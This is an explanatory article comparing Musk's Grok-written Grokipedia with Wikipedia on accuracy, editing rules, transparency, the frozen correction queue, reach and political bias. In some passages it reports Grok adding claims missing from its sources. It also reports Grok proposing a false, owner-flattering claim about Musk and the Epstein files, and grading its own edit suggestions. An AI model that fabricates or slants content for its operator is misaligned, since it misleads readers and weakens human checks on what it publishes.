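The method has some weaknesses. If Grok adds something true that Wikipedia leaves out, a check against Wikipedia will not count it as supported, which is unfair to a site meant to add what Wikipedia lacks. That can't explain the contradicted claims, unless Wikipedia is wrong. The judging model also marked too many claims as contradicted. In a sample of 99 verdicts it marked 33, while a human checker counted 24. But the same model judged both sets of articles, so this error probably doesn't explain such a large gap between them.

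These checks support Wales's prediction that Grokipedia would have many errors. The word "massive" describes the errors in the baseball entry better than those in Sanger's, most of which were small.

### How often Wikipedia is wrong

Wikipedia also has errors, and Wales told the CNBC audience that "we are not as good as they think we are". Every day for a month from 5 October 2025, Bayer, the Wikipedia editor who reviewed Rozado's study, gave ChatGPT a link to the featured article on Wikipedia's main page and asked it to find at least one error. Featured articles are Wikipedia's best. Only 0.1% of articles have this status, which requires a review by other editors.

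*AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) reports that ChatGPT found a genuine error in 28 of the 31 articles. Bayer checked each suggestion himself and confirmed 38 of the 56. A few were nitpicks, but he considered the vast majority serious. The article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, gave the wrong number of floors, apparently because of vandalism in 2020. The biography of the actress Angela Lansbury had said since 2008 that she took over ownership of the series *Murder, She Wrote*, which she never owned.

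Volunteers had left both mistakes in place for years, on pages that many people must have read. This counts against the idea that a crowd of editors will catch what a machine misses. But the 90% figure is the share of articles with at least one error. Featured articles tend to be long, so most of them could contain an error even if few of their statements were wrong. Bayer's result also isn't comparable to Adair's 32 errors, because Adair was looking for every mistake in an account of his own life.

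*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. The researchers built a system that searches Wikipedia for statements contradicting a given fact, then checked its results by hand. The estimate is a rough guide to Wikipedia's error rate. Some of those facts are correct, since one of two contradictory statements may well be right, and the method misses any error that no other article contradicts.

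### Whether better models could do the job

Leading models' factual error rates have fallen quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI published figures for ordinary ChatGPT conversations in which the model could browse the web. GPT-4o, released in 2024, got 12.9% of its factual claims wrong, and the newer GPT-5 got 4.5% wrong when it used extended reasoning. At the lower rate, an article with 200 factual claims would still contain about nine errors.

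OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). That figure is relative, so it doesn't give the share of claims that are still wrong. Chat answers also differ from encyclopedia articles, which are longer and cover many subjects that few people ask about.

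In December 2025, Wang, Xu and colleagues asked 11 AI research systems to write Wikipedia-style articles (*Wiki Live Challenge*, 2026). These systems search the web in many steps and then write a report. The researchers compared the results with 100 "Good Articles", which have passed a review by Wikipedia's editors. Volunteers had created all 100 since March 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

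Between 7.6% and 24.7% of the systems' statements contradicted the Wikipedia article, including 11.4% for Grok's research tool. The systems contradicted their own cited sources less often, in 2.9% to 6.9% of statements where the researchers could measure this, so many of the conflicts with Wikipedia may come from errors in those sources. The most thorough system covered only 31% of the facts in the Wikipedia articles.

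The systems did better on writing. A language model compared each pair of articles on 39 criteria taken from Wikipedia's guidelines, and it rated the articles by Google's Gemini 3 Pro above Wikipedia's in 58% of the comparisons. However, that model was an earlier Gemini model and may have favoured a style similar to its own. Articles on widely read subjects generally scored higher, which fits Wales's point about obscure subjects, although the link was only moderate.

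In 2024 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, tested WikiCrow, a language-model system that writes articles on human genes from the scientific literature. Biologists checked statements from WikiCrow and Wikipedia without knowing which was which, and found WikiCrow's more accurate on average. Genes are a favourable subject for such a system because they have a large technical literature and few political disputes, and many of Wikipedia's gene articles get little attention. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that no language model can write accurate encyclopedia articles.

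Wales was probably right that the models of 2025 could not write a whole encyclopedia to Wikipedia's standard without people checking the result. The systems in the *Wiki Live Challenge* were among the best available at the end of that year, yet at least one in thirteen of their statements contradicted reviewed Wikipedia articles. Some of those conflicts may be Wikipedia's mistakes, but many would have to be for the systems to meet its standard. It is much less clear that the models of December 2026 have the same limitation, since neither that test nor OpenAI's 2025 figures cover them.

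Sanger suspects that language models will never exceed the quality of their best training data. That limit wouldn't prevent a model from writing an accurate encyclopedia, which only needs to report its best sources correctly. A model that did this more reliably than volunteers would prove Musk right about accuracy, though not necessarily by orders of magnitude.

### Wikipedia's rule on machine-written text

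On 20 March 2026, the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The stated reason is that such text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. Editors approved the rule by 40 votes to 2, according to Information Age. The German Wikipedia had already voted for a comprehensive ban by a majority of almost two thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

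English Wikipedia's previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch. The new rule still lets editors ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). They may also use a model for translation.

The best evidence for the ban comes from Wiki Education, an organisation that brings students and other newcomers to Wikipedia. In the summer of 2025, it used an AI-text detector to check 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022. The detector flagged 178 of them, and about half of the organisation's staff spent a month checking these against their sources. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that did not exist. The invented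 books on the German Wikipedia are therefore not typical. But more than two thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, which means that they cited a real and relevant source for something the source did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

A sentence that fails verification may still be true, as with the death of Feist's father. To find out, an editor has to read the source and perhaps look for another. Wiki Education concluded that checking AI-written articles took its staff far longer than researching and writing them would have. That is a strong reason for a volunteer project to refuse such text, even if much of it is correct. If automated checking works, the reason is weaker for xAI, which could pay for as much checking as it likes.

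Wales does favour using AI for other jobs. He has experimented with having it search existing sources for information an article lacks, which he described in October 2025 as "kind of okay". He told AFP that AI agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. Wiki Education recommends similar uses. In autumn 2025 it asked students in seven classes to fill in a survey each time they used an AI tool for their Wikipedia work. In 87% of the 102 responses, students said the tool had helped, mostly with finding gaps in articles and tracking down sources. No student reported using one to draft text.

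## Who can see and correct the text, and how commentators judged the two models

Soon after Grokipedia's launch, Wales told The Verge that he doubted anybody would trust an encyclopedia with "a thumb on the scales". IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Cofounder Slams Elon Musk's Grokipedia As 'Thumb On The Scales'* repeated the remark. Wales explained his doubt in his August 2026 interview with Thoma, saying that outsiders don't know how Grok produces the text, what data xAI trained it on, or what instructions it follows. He added that the result seems to match some of Musk's political views.

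This objection would hold even if Grok made no more mistakes than Wikipedia's volunteers, because a reader who finds an accurate article cannot know whether a new instruction to Grok will later slant it.

### Musk's case for the machine

Musk thinks a machine built to seek the truth can be more objective than quarrelling volunteers. In a podcast remark quoted by PolitiFact, he said he wants Grok to check Wikipedia's articles against the rest of the public internet.

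This argument has some merit. Taha Yasseri studies technology and society at Trinity College Dublin and co-wrote the study of the two sites' news sources. Although he does not support Grokipedia, Yasseri (2025) points out in an article for The Conversation that people who volunteer for a project like Wikipedia tend to share motivations, values and often political leanings. Between 80% and 90% of the English edition's editors identify as male. Grok is not subject to this self-selection, and it can apply one standard to millions of articles.

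But somebody at xAI has to choose that standard, and Grok would apply a slanted standard as consistently as a fair one. CJR cites a New York Times analysis that found Musk had manipulated the Grok chatbot's responses case by case. This makes Wales's suspicion reasonable, though it doesn't prove that Musk has done the same to the encyclopedia. An article from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), objects to the aim, arguing that an encyclopedia should record what is currently known by relying on other people's expertise, and should not claim to know the truth in advance.

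Wikipedia isn't fully transparent either. Readers can see each change to an article and the arguments about it, but many editors use pseudonyms, and readers can't find out what an editor has read or how they vote. Editors sometimes have good reasons to hide their identities. In the podcast interview *Wikipedia, Ref-Working, and the Battle Over Reality* (DiResta, Wales and Patja, 2025), Wales describes Russian volunteers who abandoned accounts tied to their real names and now edit more anonymously.

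Wales thinks showing disagreement builds trust. Wikipedia puts a warning on an article when editors dispute its neutrality, and he jokes that the New York Times should do the same when its newsroom has had a big fight over a story. He thought Facebook's fact-checkers mostly did a good job, but he "wasn't that unhappy" when Facebook ended its fact-checking programme, because he found it too top-down and not transparent enough.

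Wales's prediction that nobody will trust Grokipedia is less convincing than his claim that nobody has much reason to trust it. He told Thoma that he uses AI extensively himself, so he knows that people will rely on systems they can't inspect.

### One correction in each system

Grokipedia gave the wrong subtitle for a book by the columnist who wrote Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025). If Wikipedia had made this mistake, almost any reader could have corrected it, since most edits need no approval. Another editor watching the page of recent changes might undo the correction and ask for a source. The two would then argue on the talk page, and the article's history would keep both versions.

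Wales says editors settle such arguments by Wikipedia's policies rather than by counting votes, though they sometimes take straw polls. A hundred new accounts repeating one opinion are more likely to be blocked than to win the argument. He admits that talk pages are hard for outsiders to read, because they can't tell a habitual troublemaker from a respected editor. Journalists have reported a troublemaker's complaints as a major revolt.

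On Grokipedia, the columnist had to register, suggest the change with a citation and wait for Grok to decide. *Grokipedia update editing mess*, a Verge article reproduced by TechYes, describes a simple form in which a reader highlights text, clicks "Suggest Edit" and summarises the change, and can also add new wording and sources. The site then showed a total of 22,319 approved edits, but the reporter could not see what they were, which pages they were on or who had suggested them. Each article now has a public log of suggestions and decisions.

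Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies online manipulation, had more trouble getting her Grokipedia biography corrected. She thought the first half was very good and full of details from old interviews. The second half relied on a congressional report that she considers false and politically motivated, and Grok had added claims that weren't in its sources. There was no talk page, so she argued with Grok in the suggestion box. Two and a half weeks later, after she had written about the entry in The Atlantic, Grok compared her complaint with the source, found she was right and changed the text. She could read its reasoning, but she thought the new passage was long-winded and made little sense.

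Grokipedia's system probably makes the most sense for somebody in DiResta's position. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest policy discourages people from editing their own biographies, and Adair has left his alone for that reason, though he thinks it emphasises the wrong things. On Grokipedia, he could submit a correction himself without persuading a group of strangers. But if Grok rejected it, he would have nobody else to ask.

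### Grok as its own editor

In the first months after Grokipedia's launch, Grok took a median of roughly three minutes to decide on a suggestion, according to data collected by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. The main finding of the centre's analysis, published through CJR in February 2026, was that Grok itself had become the largest source of suggestions. The number it submitted rose steeply in December 2025 and soon made up more than three quarters of the total.

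Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. In one case, it suggested adding to the entry on the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected the idea, as a Wikipedia editor might well have, on the grounds that the addition would favour "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance".

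Grok made a worse suggestion on 31 January 2026, when it proposed adding to Musk's entry that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned him. A batch released the day before mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok accepted the suggestion. Having the same model review its own suggestions is a poor safeguard against such mistakes, since whatever misled it the first time could easily mislead it again.

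### The halt and the restart

By the summer of 2026, DiResta had noticed that some suggestions had been pending more than six weeks. She and Ronald Robertson, a Stanford researcher, first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. They tested this by suggesting a plain fact, that SpaceX had gone public in June. Other readers had already suggested the same edit, some the day after the share sale, and were still waiting.

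DiResta and Robertson then looked for the site's most popular pages, because those seemed the most likely to be changing. Grokipedia has no public ranking, but its search box suggests the most-viewed pages whose titles contain a given word. They searched for the 10,000 most common title words and found more than 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, with 225,496 suggestions in total. Grok had not accepted or rejected any of these suggestions in the previous three months. On the entry for ChatGPT, it approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day they were submitted, and left every later one "in review".

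In all, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People had submitted only roughly 3,000 on these pages since late April, an average of 216 a week, so most of the queue was apparently older than the halt. Spam doesn't explain the halt, because readers and Grok had labelled 97% of all submissions as factual updates, and before April Grok had approved about three quarters of those.

Grok might also have still been rewriting articles, and only the queue had frozen. DiResta and Robertson checked about 480 pages for which the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine held copies from before and after 24 April. The text had not changed on any of them.

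They also found that the log doesn't reliably show what Grok decided. Each suggestion is attached to a particular passage, and a mass rewrite on 14 March seems to have broken many of these links. The software then relabelled accepted edits as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found." In the Tow Center's saved data, Grok had approved ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales. The live site listed nine as rejected, though their contents seemed to be in the article. This looks like a software fault rather than a cover-up.

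Some of Grokipedia's regular contributors cared that it had stopped updating, despite the headline of Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026). Thirteen people had made 42.6% of all the human suggestions in the sample, nearly 40,000, and the busiest had submitted more than 8,000. One frequent contributor complained in June that the queue had been stuck for over 50 days. He said that somebody at xAI had acknowledged the problem but could not tell him when it would end.

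Updates resumed in late September. In November, Adair wrote that the site was "still a hot mess" and that its more colourful homepage always seemed to feature the article on Musk. The errors he found in his own entries, described earlier, suggest that the restart had not solved the accuracy problem.

The halt supports Wales's argument better than anything he said himself. One company could stop all corrections to an encyclopedia of six million articles, and its most devoted contributors could not find out why. The Wikimedia Foundation could also shut down Wikipedia's servers, but volunteers would know at once, and the licence would let them continue with a copy elsewhere.

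### How many people the two encyclopedias reach

Grokipedia's traffic peaked at more than 460,000 visitors on 28 October 2025 and then fell to around 30,000 users a day, according to Beutler Ink's *Hickory dickory Grok, AI on the block*. English Wikipedia was averaging 230 million page views a day at the time. Grokipedia's traffic has since recovered somewhat. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb of 6.7 million visits in June 2026, or about 220,000 a day, which made Grokipedia the 11,022nd most visited website in the world.

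The site's own counters show much higher numbers, including over 83 million views for the entry on Barack Obama. That is more than the whole site would get in a year at June's rate, so the counters probably include a lot of automated traffic.

Chatbots make more use of Grokipedia than these visitor numbers would suggest. An analysis published in March 2026 by Ahrefs, a company that tracks web searches, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. Grokipedia therefore had roughly one seventieth of Wikipedia's chatbot citations, but only about a thousandth of English Wikipedia's traffic. (The second ratio is rough, because it compares visits with page views from different months.)

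Someone who gets a Grokipedia fact through a chatbot is even less likely to see the log or the correction form, and won't know if the article has been frozen for months. Yasseri warns of this in Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the risks of invented knowledge*, writing that "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability".

### Wikipedia is biased, but is a machine any better?

Yasseri thinks Musk is right that Wikipedia is biased. Its editors can use only published sources, so it inherits the biases of the media and universities. But Grok was trained on much the same material, including Wikipedia itself, so before the launch he doubted that it could avoid the same slant. He cited a test of four language models on 2,500 political questions, in which Grok was the most neutral but still left of centre.

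That forecast was only partly right. Grok copied much of Wikipedia, including whatever bias the copied pages had. But several of the studies described earlier found that political articles shifted to the right when Grok rewrote them, which would not follow from Yasseri's argument about shared training data.

His other argument has held up better. A language model can produce what researchers call an "illusion of consensus", a confident answer that hides how much people disagree. On Wikipedia, readers can see the disputes in talk pages and edit histories. In a Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences paper quoted by DiResta and Robertson, Yasseri and Mohammadi likewise write that openness makes bias "visible and contestable", whereas "opaque, automated authorship" hides it in the model.

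Prospect's columnist places Grokipedia in a much older tradition. Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, published in France from 1751, had around 150 named contributors and put radical and orthodox views side by side, until the king suspended it for "destroying royal authority". The Great Soviet Encyclopedia, by contrast, set out to show that socialist culture was superior. The columnist thinks Grokipedia recalls the encyclopedias before Diderot, which merged their contributors into one voice with the blessing of the church or the monarch. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, takes a similar view, and told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". (The two are friends and often write together, so these are not quite independent verdicts.)

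The comparison fairly describes who has the last word, but it's less convincing as a warning, because Musk can't suppress Wikipedia the way a king could suppress Diderot's volumes. Tech Policy Press' *Grokipedia Won’t Destroy Knowledge, But It Might Divide Us More* makes the more moderate prediction that people who come to depend on Grokipedia will mostly be radicalised already. The danger is that they will find new justifications for their views and share fewer facts with everybody else.

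### Does openness matter if few readers edit?

Wales told Thoma that Wikipedia has roughly 60,000 to 80,000 regular editors worldwide, and that about 5,000 very active ones do most of the work. That is one very active editor for every 13,000 articles. Nearly everyone else only reads. The mistakes Bayer found in featured articles had survived for years although anybody could have corrected them.

Openness doesn't guarantee that somebody will check a given sentence, but it helps most once somebody is suspicious. White could reconstruct the cuts to the Clinton biography from the public history, and millions of people who never edit can benefit from that kind of work. DiResta and Robertson had a harder time with Grokipedia, whose public feed of edits had disappeared by early March. They discovered the relabelled decisions only because the Tow Center had saved a copy of the data.

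A reader who finds a bias on Wikipedia may be unable to remove it, because the correction needs a source that the editors will accept. Sanger argues in Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026) that very few of the heavily restricted sources are left-wing, and that Wikipedians understand the reason better than they admit. Wales answers, as White does, that the right has more low-quality outlets, and suggests that "some right-wing billionaire funders should fund some quality media". If Sanger is correct, conservatives can join the argument, but under rules that favour the other side. They can still read those rules and the debates behind them, whereas no one outside xAI can read Grok's instructions.

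### Machines that suggest and people who decide

Some critics of Grokipedia still like part of the idea. DiResta and Robertson say Grokipedia has many thorough, well-structured articles, and that an AI-assisted encyclopedia could cover more events and people than Wikipedia, particularly with "humans in the loop". Adair wants Wikipedia's overworked editors to use AI's research abilities but leave the writing to people.

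Wales holds a similar view. He told DiResta about a French volunteer whose hobby is replacing dead links in old articles. A program could find the broken link, work out which statement it supported and propose a few new sources, leaving the volunteer the more interesting work of judging whether a source backs the statement. He would also like a bot to flag when two language editions treat the same subject very differently, so that a person can find out why.

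DiResta told him about a similar use of AI on X, Musk's own network. X's Community Notes feature attaches a correction to a post only if raters from both left and right find it helpful. Many notes written by people don't get that agreement. Research by Google DeepMind suggests that a language model can write notes in neutral wording that more people accept, while the raters still decide what appears. Yasseri and his colleagues found that the outside source these notes cite most often is Wikipedia. Musk therefore already owns a system that requires approval from people who disagree with each other, but Grokipedia's articles don't need such approval.
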